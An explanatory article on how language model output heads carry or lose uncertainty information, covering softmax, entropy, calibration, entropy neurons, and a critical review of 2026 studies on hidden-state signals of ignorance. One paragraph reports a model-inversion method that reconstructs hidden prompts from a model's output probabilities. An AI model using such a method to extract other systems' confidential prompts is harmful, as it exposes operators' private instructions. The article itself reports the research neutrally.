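# Preserving uncertainty information in language model output heads

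## How a language model produces its output, and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. The network's last component, the output head, turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are a reasonable starting point for judging how far to trust an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction, whereas somebody has to prompt the model for a statement like "I am 80% sure". Some researchers suspect that the internal state contains signs of ignorance that the scores leave out, and they look for ways to train models so that those signs reach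 the output.

### From hidden state to token

Each layer of the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token so far. This vector is the token's hidden state, and the part of the network that computes hidden states is called the backbone. To predict the next token, the model uses only the last layer's hidden state for the most recent token, which we call $h$ and which has $d$ numbers.

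First comes a normalization. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe the simpler of the two common versions, RMSNorm:

$$u = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} + \beta$$

The division gives every vector practically the same length and keeps its direction; $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model then rescales each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma$ and, in some designs, adds a learned offset $\beta$. (Papers disagree on whether "final hidden state" means the vector before this step or after it.)

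The output head is a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying gives the logits, one raw score per token:

$$z = W u$$

The vocabulary is usually far larger than the hidden state. The worked case in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) has 768 numbers going in and 50,257 logits coming out. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

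$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1, which whoever runs the model can set.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) includes the prompt "She poured the milk into the". If the only possible next tokens were "cup", "glass" and "bowl", with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax at temperature 1 would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of "cup" to 87%.

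Finally, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again. The reader sees "cup" but not its 67% probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a ten-token answer 35%. Researchers who use this product as a confidence score therefore often correct it for length.

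### What next-token training rewards

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of existing text. Its loss at each position is $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the actual next token and $q(y)$ is the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit for a token given 50% probability and 2 bits for a token given 25%. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the text.

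Entropy is the closely related measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A certain outcome has entropy 0 and a 50/50 choice has 1 bit. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as a sum of two parts. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token in a given context and $q$ the model's prediction, the expected loss there is

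$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first part does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction is from the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

A model therefore minimizes its average loss by reporting the true probability. Suppose "cup" follows 70% of the time and something else follows 30% of the time. A model that reports 70% for "cup" loses 0.88 bits on average, compared with 1.10 bits if it reports 90% and 1.00 if it reports 50%. A score on which the true probability is the best report is called a proper scoring rule. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) includes a short proof that the log loss is proper and that the expected loss from reporting the true probabilities is the entropy.

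Training rewards a language model for matching how often tokens follow contexts in text. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Two models with the same next-token distribution therefore get the same loss, whatever the reasons behind that distribution.

### One bit, two situations

If a good language model is asked whether a fair coin about to be tossed will land heads or tails, it gives each answer a probability of 50%. If it is asked which of two villages has the older church, and nothing in its training text helps answer the question, it also gives each answer 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

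The two cases differ in whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. One sentence from a parish history would settle the church question, but no extra context or training data would let anyone predict a fair coin flip with more than 50% accuracy, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes. Uncertainty from missing knowledge, as with the churches, is called epistemic. Uncertainty that no further information can reduce, as with the coin, is called aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice.

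A standard formula splits the total. Let $Y$ be the answer and $J$ the facts that the model lacks and could in principle learn:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid J) + I(J; Y)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain if $J$ were known, and the second, the mutual information, is the amount of entropy that learning $J$ would remove. The sum is 1 + 0 for the coin and 0 + 1 for the churches. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) builds a formal problem with a region for each case, one where the labels are coin flips and one where they equal a hidden bit.

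The next-token distribution determines only the left-hand side, so its entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) also notes. Recording the difference requires another quantity, such as a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to several possible next-token distributions.

Unlike the result of a coin flip, an answer in language can be worded in several ways. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it begins with "Paris" half the time and with "It's" or "The" a quarter of the time each, the entropy of the first token is 1.5 bits. By that measure, the model is less certain about the capital of France, which it knows, than about the churches, which it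 knows nothing about.

Nakkiran and colleagues remove the effect of wording by sampling many answers, having a second language model reduce each to a short canonical form, and adding up the shares of answers that mean the same thing. "Paris" then accounts for all the answers, and the entropy falls to zero. This method requires many generations per question, and the entropy in the coin and churches examples stays at 1 bit each.

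Real cases of pure ignorance can have much more than 1 bit of entropy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would have an entropy of about 8.5 bits, all of it epistemic. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

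### Where researchers put the line

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than the coin and the churches suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result with better than 50% accuracy. The uncertainty in this textbook aleatoric example would then be epistemic. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) make the same point about a die roll in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, and contrast it with radioactive decay, where standard quantum mechanics leaves nothing further to find out. For nearly every topic a language model's output covers, then, "irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only given the information included in a particular description of the problem.

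Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible by more data" leaves open which data. In Young's construction, every training example comes from the coin-flip region. More examples from that region reveal nothing about the hidden bit, but a single example from the other region reveals it. Uncertainty about the bit therefore doesn't count as epistemic under the usual definition (what goes away with more training data), but does count under the usual measure (the mutual information above). Similarly, a billion more web pages wouldn't help with the church question if none of them mentioned the parish.

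The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even less clear for chatbots, because they can ask questions. When a user's question is ambiguous, the uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the conversation so far, but reducible if the chatbot may ask a follow-up question. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* discusses this case and several outright contradictions. One concerns a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, "certainly yes" and "certainly no", which is roughly the situation in the church example. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses say it is close to zero. The post also cites a comparison of twelve practical estimation methods, in which the "aleatoric"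 and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were largely measuring the same thing.

The distinction can still be useful, but a claim to have measured epistemic uncertainty means little without a statement of what could have reduced it. For language models, one workable answer is a better model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) takes tokens on which a small model is uncertain and runs a much larger model on the same text. The small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic where the larger model is confident and as roughly aleatoric where both are uncertain, although some of those tokens are surely ones the larger model hasn't learned either.

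### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model whose answers at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from all such answers would lower its loss, and because this correction is simple, training should usually make it. Kalai and colleagues derive a crude form of calibration. They take all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and renormalize. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ then equals, up to its sign, the gap between the total probability that the model gives these responses and how often they occur. If the gap isn't zero, a small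 change in $s$ would lower the loss.

Most measurements find that language models are well calibrated, at least just after pretraining. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public model checkpoints, the loss improved by less than 0.34%. Later training, particularly reinforcement learning, often makes calibration worse. It is hard to say how much worse it is in current products, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

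Calibration is a weak requirement. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a more uncertain score than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

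Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers.

| Score | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 each | 0.7 each | yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | no | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Mixed | four at 0.8, three at 0.6 | one at 0.8, two at 0.6 | yes | 0.62 | 0.20 |

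The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The inflated score is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a cutoff at 0.97 catches all three. The mixed score is calibrated, since four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and three of the five at 0.6 are right. Of its 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 8 are in the correct order, 10 are tied and 3 are reversed. Counting each tie as half gives (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule and reflects both calibration and how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

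The constant score has the more serious defect. Given enough answers with known outcomes, we can repair the inflated score by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0. This leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. No mapping can repair the constant score, because it contains no information about which answers are correct.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also withheld 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, far above any value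 they found reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

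## What it means for the output layer to lose information

The claim that a language model "loses" information about its uncertainty can mean four things. They differ in where the information disappears, and therefore in what could restore it.

| Claim | If true, where the signal remains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled text loses the signal | The next-token probabilities | Show the probabilities |
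| Summaries such as the highest probability lose it | The full set of probabilities | Compute a better summary |
| The full logits lose it | The final hidden state | Add a head that reads the hidden state |
| The final hidden state has already lost it | Earlier layers, or nowhere | Read earlier layers, or retrain the backbone |

The claims about text and summaries are true. The claim about the logits is almost always false if "lose" means that the signal can't be recovered, but a weaker version of the claim is important.

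### Text and summaries

A single answer of "cup" is compatible with any distribution that gives "cup" some probability. Drawing more answers recovers the distribution, but slowly. After 100 draws, the standard error on a probability of 67% is still about 5 percentage points.

Someone who has only a single response can judge the model's uncertainty only from the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) groups detection methods by the source of their uncertainty information. Methods that rely on wording were best at flagging responses that express uncertainty and worst at flagging confabulations, which contain no verbal cue. Among the methods that use uncertainty, those that read internal states detected confabulations best.

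The highest probability and the entropy each reduce tens of thousands of probabilities to one number. Suppose the model that had three ways of beginning its answer about the capital of France is asked for the month of a stranger's birth, and gives "March" 50%, "June" 25% and "May" 25%. The highest probability and the entropy are the same as they were for the capital. A reader can distinguish the two cases from the full distributions, which include the tokens, because "Paris" and "It's" may lead to the same answer while "March" and "June" do not.

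### What the logits determine

In a model with 768-number states and 50,257 tokens, the output head's formula $z = Wu$ amounts to 50,257 equations for the 768 unknown coordinates of the normalized state $u$. If two states $u$ and $u'$ had the same logits, then $W(u - u')$ would be zero. When $W$ has full column rank, which means that no column is a combination of the others, this can happen only if $u = u'$. The state then follows from the logits by least squares:

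$$u = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top z$$

Softmax removes very little information. The probabilities determine the differences between logits, so they determine the logits up to an added constant. Two different hidden states can therefore produce identical probabilities only if their logits differ by exactly the same amount for every token in the vocabulary, which is unlikely with a trained output matrix.

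Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this algebra to compress a model's outputs in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They took the log ratios between the probabilities of $d$ tokens and that of one reference token, which gives $d$ linear equations for the $d$ coordinates of the state. They estimated that about 4,600 log-probabilities could replace the full 100,277 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from such compressed outputs, and it recovered 51% of test prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. A random set of $d + 100$ tokens worked better than the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ have almost linearly dependent rows in $W$.

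Normalization puts every state on a sphere, which the affine step and the output head then stretch. Finlayson and colleagues undid these later steps for four open models. Each model's log-probabilities landed back on its own sphere, several orders of magnitude closer to it than any other model's did.

Normalization discards almost all information about the length of the hidden state. A little remains because the small constant $\varepsilon$ in the divisor makes short vectors come out slightly shorter than long ones. LayerNorm, a common version of normalization, also discards the mean of the coordinates by subtracting it.

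### What the final hidden state determines

Strictly speaking, the backbone almost never drops the signal before the output head, even though many of its parts map different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different prompts lead to different final states at the last token. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth activation functions, random initial weights and any finite number of gradient steps.

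The proof relies on how smoothly the network's output varies with its weights. For any pair of prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a smooth function of the weights, and a function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Randomly drawn weights therefore fall outside the zero set, and gradient steps do not move them into it. The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final states were 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of one millionth. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to the next-token distribution, but notes that real models use numbers of finite precision.

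Uncertainty information is present at every stage before sampling, but presence is too weak a test, since an encrypted file also contains its whole message. If a final state identifies the prompt, someone who has the weights can reconstruct the prompt, rerun the model and recompute every internal signal, but a small head attached to the last layer cannot. For practical use, a simple function such as a linear probe must be able to pick out the signal, and testing this requires experiments on hidden states.

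### A signal with almost no effect

A small example shows how the logits can contain a signal that is useless in practice. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a state with two coordinates, and leave out normalization for now:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the second coordinate is 0 when the model has learned the relevant fact and 3 when it has not.

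| State | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, −2, 0 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 |
| (1, 3) | 2, −2, 0.03 | 0.864, 0.016, 0.120 |

A probe that checks whether the second coordinate is above 1.5 separates the two states without error. The highest probability differs by only 0.003 between them. That would be enough to distinguish them if nothing else changed, but the first coordinate varies from question to question. Lowering it from 1 to 0.99 also reduces the highest probability to 0.864, so we cannot use a confidence score to distinguish a missing fact from a tiny shift in the evidence.

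The matrix has full column rank, and exact probabilities do give the second coordinate back:

$$u_2 = 100 \, \ln \frac{p_3}{\sqrt{p_1 p_2}}$$

The factor of 100 also multiplies any error. With the rounded probabilities in the table, the formula gives −0.7 and 2.0 instead of 0 and 3. Telling the two states apart from sampled tokens alone, with a 5% chance of error, would take about 115,000 draws. Rounding in the number format can erase the difference completely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 shifted by 0.03 would round back to 20.

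For a matrix of any size, the singular values describe how strongly each direction affects the logits. Moving the state one unit along a direction with singular value $\sigma$ moves the logit vector by a distance of $\sigma$. The two singular values here are 2.83 and 0.01. The same numbers govern training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = W^\top (p - y)$$

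where $y$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others. Its second coordinate is $0.01\,(p_3 - y_3)$, which can never exceed 0.01 in size. If a model happened to store a sign of ignorance in this direction, the gradient through the output head would do little to strengthen, correct or remove it.

### Entropy neurons

Real output heads have such weak directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed the singular values of GPT-2 Small's output head. The model's states have 768 numbers, and the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. They call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space.

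A neuron in the last layer adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with a long output vector should be doing something useful. Yet some neurons have long output vectors and hardly any direct effect on the logits, because they write almost entirely into the effective null space.

These neurons act through normalization, as the example shows once we put RMSNorm back in. It rescales (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (1, 3) to (0.45, 1.34). Both results have the same length, so the large second coordinate makes the first one smaller. The probability of the first token falls from 94% to 63%, but the ranking of the three tokens stays the same. Adding length in a direction that barely affects the logits therefore works much like raising the temperature. These neurons are called entropy neurons because this raises the entropy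 of the output.

(In a real model, one coordinate has much less leverage. If 768 coordinates have a typical size of 1, moving one of them from 0 to 3 lengthens the vector by about 0.6%. An entropy neuron needs its long output vector to have any effect, and a modest signal in a weak direction can still go almost unnoticed.)

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time to its average value and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement with the normalization divisor also held constant. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor could not change. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

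One use of entropy neurons is to limit the model's confidence on repeated text. When GPT-2 Small reads 100 tokens and then the same 100 again, it predicts the second copy with high confidence. Limiting the strongest entropy neuron to its average activation from the first copy made the model even more confident, cutting entropy on the second copy by up to a further 70%. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron's normal behavior as a hedge that slightly increases loss when the model is right but prevents a very large loss when it is confident and wrong.

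In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced every normalization in GPT-2 models with a fixed linear step and fine-tuned the models to work without normalization. Entropy neurons then had no effect, and the models became overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The increase in overconfidence was large enough that they suspect other causes as well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training, so these neurons don't account for how post-training changes a model's confidence.

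Entropy neurons are evidence that weak directions can still affect the output, since the model uses these directions to regulate it. The neurons scale all the logits by roughly the same factor, which flattens the output whether the cause was repeated text or something else. The cause can therefore be lost from the output, but a head that reads the hidden state still has access to the neuron's activation.

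### Corrections in the late layers

Confidence also changes before the final normalization. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the output head to the hidden state after each layer while models answered multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. Calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell through the last layer, 31, as the overconfidence was partly corrected. Llama and Mistral models showed similar curves. Some of the apparent miscalibration may come from the method, since training fits the output head to the last layer only.

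Averaging the changes that the last three layers make to the hidden state gave a "calibration direction". Adding a little more of this direction reduced calibration error without hurting accuracy, including on questions from other subjects. The direction found in Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or LLaMA 2. The calibration direction did not lie in the effective null space, so this correction works differently from entropy neurons and acts at least partly through directions that affect the logits.

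Joshi and colleagues also deleted the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of the output head's singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration error moved slightly in both directions. Entropy neurons change the divisor in the normalization, which comes before the output head. They can therefore still shrink the logits after the weak directions are deleted, so these results are not evidence against them.

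### Can softmax say "I don't know"?

Some people on internet forums argue that softmax itself loses information about uncertainty. Probabilities must sum to one over the vocabulary, so a model that lacks a fact can only spread its probability over plausible tokens, and it does the same when a question has several acceptable answers. The two situations call for different responses. "When does the museum open?" needs a follow-up question if the user hasn't named a museum, whereas the question about the two village churches needs a search. Training a model to write "I don't know" supposedly doesn't help, because those words are just another learned continuation. The program then adds the token it draws to the context without recording how uncertain the choice was.

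A single entropy value cannot distinguish ignorance about which of two villages is the right answer from the randomness of a coin toss. A softmax distribution can, even though its probabilities must sum to one, because the vocabulary includes words for expressing ignorance. Suppose a model gives each village 49% and gives "I", as the start of "I don't know", 2%. Raising the logit of "I" by 6.1 changes the probabilities to 5% for each village and 90% for "I". The villages are still equally likely relative to each other, so the distribution contains both the chance of abstaining and the odds between the answers. For the coin toss, the model could leave "I" at 2%.

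A model learns "I don't know" as a continuation just as it learns "Paris", so the fact that the phrase is learned proves little. It matters more whether the model produces the phrase when it lacks the fact, and next-token training rewards this only to the extent that the training text follows that pattern. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes one possible account of stated confidence, in which it is a readout of the probabilities of the answer tokens. If that account were complete, stated confidence could not add any information to those probabilities.

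The text does not label which tokens were guesses, and this matters for any other program that receives only the text. The model loses less of this information because it computes later tokens with access to its hidden states at earlier positions, so it could still follow a guess with "but I'm not sure".

A second reply is that softmax confidence tracks missing knowledge better than the argument implies. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines how well image classifiers' softmax confidence separates images like their training data from images of an unrelated kind. Softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 in published tests, and methods designed for this task typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

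They explain this by writing the logit for class $i$ as a product, where $z$ is now the classifier's final-layer vector, $w_i$ the weight vector for the class, and $\theta_i$ the angle between them:

$$\|w_i\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_i$$

Unfamiliar images tend either to lack the features that the network has learned to extract, which makes $z$ shorter, or to combine them in unusual ways, so that $z$ aligns poorly with every class vector. Training tends to spread the class vectors evenly, and when they are spread this way, both effects lower the highest probability. Only part of this applies to language models, because their final normalization removes the length of $z$ before the output head can use it.

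Pearce and colleagues also estimated where the signal is lost. Across five datasets, the entropy of the softmax output had an average AUROC of 0.884. A density model, which scores how unusual a final-layer vector is compared with those from training, averaged 0.926 on the same networks. The 0.042 difference reflects usable signal in the final layer that the entropy missed. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap to a perfect score, to familiar and unfamiliar images landing in the same region of the final layer. By this estimate, more was lost before the output layer than in it. A better density model might find more signal in the final layer, and some of the 0.074 would then count as lost in the output layer. In networks pretrained on a large image collection, almost nothing was lost at either point, with an AUROC of 0.995 for entropy and 1.000 for the density model.

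Most of the images in these tests had one clear label. When classes overlap, a good classifier often correctly assigns high uncertainty to familiar inputs, so high uncertainty is a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. Such overlap is common in text, where many contexts allow dozens of reasonable next words, so the entropy of a next-token distribution is probably a worse guide to missing knowledge than these figures suggest.

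## Evidence that hidden states hold more than the output shows

Two research teams concluded in 2026 that a language model's hidden states encode when it lacks knowledge, but that this signal does not reach the output. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, attribute the loss to the output head, which they say "systematically erases" the signal. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, first attributed it to directions of the hidden state that barely affect the logits, then revised the paper and made a much narrower claim. Both teams found structure in hidden states that a single entropy value does not capture. There is less evidence that this structure represents a lack of knowledge, and the least evidence that the output head causes the loss.

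### Invented entities with five-digit codes

It is hard to establish which real facts a model has learned, so Liang and colleagues invented some. They gave random five-digit codes to 1,600 entities named E000000 to E001599 and taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 36 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. They used LoRA adapters, which leave an original weight matrix $M$ frozen and add a small trained correction:

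$$M + BA$$

Here $B$ has only 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so there are few numbers to train. The output head stayed frozen throughout. The main results come from an adapter on the feed-forward part of each layer. Training this kind of adapter to memorize 1,600 codes took about a quarter as many steps as training one on the attention weights that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. The requests for codes in the main training examples used 53 wordings.

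When the team asked about entities outside the training set, the adapted model produced codes anyway, all of them wrong. To tell these answers from real recall, the team averaged the final-layer hidden state for each learned entity $i$ over a few wordings of the question, which gave a center $m_i$. The geometric margin of a question $x$ is the distance from its hidden state, taken just before the first digit of the answer, to the nearest center:

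$$\delta(x) = \min_i \|h(x) - m_i\|$$

They call the region around a center an attractor basin. In their account, the computation pulls a state near a center toward the memorized code, while a state far from every center drifts.

The table gives their averages for 450 test questions. The last column is the sum of the average margin and the average gap between the two nearest centers.

| Question | Number | Right | Entropy | Distance to nearest center | Distance to second-nearest |
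|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entity | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 | 133.4 |
| Learned entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 | 132.2 |
| Learned entity, prompt gives a different code | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 | 141.7 |
| Unseen entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 | 142.5 |
| Unseen entity, prompt gives a code | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 | 153.9 |

Over all 450 questions, the margin had an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy 0.968. Liang and colleagues emphasize a harsher comparison between the 200 learned entities in the first row and the 100 unseen ones in the fourth. A cutoff on the margin caught every wrong answer without rejecting a right one, while an entropy cutoff that caught every wrong answer also rejected 99.5% of the right ones. But the single most confident error determines that entropy cutoff. About 13% of the wrong answers had almost no entropy, and a cutoff that let those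 through could probably catch the rest while rejecting far fewer right answers. Entropy's AUROC on these 300 questions was still 0.981.

The margin worked poorly when the prompt contradicted a learned code, with an AUROC below 0.75. In 96% of those cases the nearest center still belonged to the entity in the question, so the distance did little to predict wrong answers.

### What the margin measures

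The distances in the table suggest that the margin mostly reflects whether a question is on a list of things the model has learned. A learned entity is 22 from the nearest center, normally its own, and 133 from the next one. An unseen entity has no center of its own and is also 133 from the nearest one. If we deleted a learned entity's center from the list, its margin would look like an unseen entity's, although the model would still know the code. Unlike entropy, the margin requires such a list. Liang and colleagues had one because they wrote it, but nobody has one for the pretraining of a general-purpose model.

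The names may also have made the task easier. The learned entities have numbers up to 1599 in their names, while the unseen entities in the paper's samples of wrong codes have numbers from 2000 up. A hidden state that recorded only the first few digits of the name would differ between the two groups.

Having the list does not always make the margin reliable. When the team trained feed-forward adapters on a single wording, the margin's AUROC fell from 0.95 with 25 entities to 0.43 with 1,600. The model still recalled the codes perfectly in that wording, so a model can evidently store 1,600 facts without forming basins that the margin can detect. The margin works only if questions about one entity land close together however they are worded, and training on 53 wordings seems to have produced this.

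Liang and colleagues then tested the original model, with no adapter, on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. The margin reached an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. They take this to confirm that basins are a general feature of pretrained models.

However, they built the centers only from the 149 questions the model answered correctly. Each of these questions had a center made from its own paraphrases, while the 47 wrongly answered questions had none. Centers built from 149 randomly picked questions would probably have separated those questions from the rest just as well, because paraphrases of one question tend to lie closer together than different questions do. The reported averages support this. Correctly answered questions were 44.7 from the nearest center and about 81 from the second-nearest, while wrongly answered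 questions were 87.5 from the nearest. Without their own centers, the correctly answered questions would have looked much like the wrongly answered ones.

A logistic regression probe on the same hidden states needs no list of centers, and its AUROC was 0.809, well above entropy's. However, the model answered 115 of the 120 questions about capitals correctly and only 34 of the 76 others, so a score based only on whether a question was about a capital would have done slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83.

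Using centers from capitals alone, the margin had an AUROC of 0.171 on languages, 0.528 on continents, and 0.849 on both combined. The combined figure can exceed both separate figures only if the margin distinguishes the two kinds of question and the model does worse on one of them. The team also trained a small network on capitals to predict the margin from the hidden state. It scored 1.000 on languages, the same as entropy, and 0.620 on continents, where entropy scored 0.512.

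On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model got only 59 right. Centers built from those 59 answers gave an AUROC of 0.858, though the same objection applies to this result. Centers built from capitals gave 0.476.

Other work suggests that no single geometry separates true from false answers. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) measured distances to the average hidden states of true and hallucinated answers. For one set of short factual questions, the AUROC was about 0.98 in three small models but 0.57 in Llama-3.1-8B. For summaries, it was between 0.51 and 0.68. Some perfect scores appeared as early as layer 1, which suggests that the true and false answers in that dataset differ in superficial ways. Cherukuri and Varshney also use "basin" in nearly the opposite sense to Liang and colleagues, for whom hallucination is the absence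 of a basin. In Cherukuri and Varshney's theory, hallucinated answers collapse toward a default state that the model reaches when the prompt contains little information.

### Whether the output head is to blame

Before training on codes, the model refused to give codes for unseen entities. It began to invent them only when the team switched an adapter on. The output head was the same frozen matrix in both cases, so it could produce a refusal. The adapter changed the hidden states that the head received.

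Narrow fine-tuning is a simpler explanation for the confident errors. A model trained on about 150,000 questions about codes, each followed by five digits, learns to follow such questions with five digits. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training data included refusals. An appendix describes 1,000 added examples in which the right response to an unknown entity was to refuse, but the caption to the list of wordings gives the number of refusal examples as zero. If the training data did include the 1,000 examples, the model's failure to refuse is more surprising, and fine-tuning explains it less well.

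The full logits also determine the normalized hidden state, as the least-squares formula shows, so anyone with the list of centers could compute a version of the margin from the logits. The experiment compares a distance that uses a list of learned facts with an entropy that doesn't, and both could be computed after the output head.

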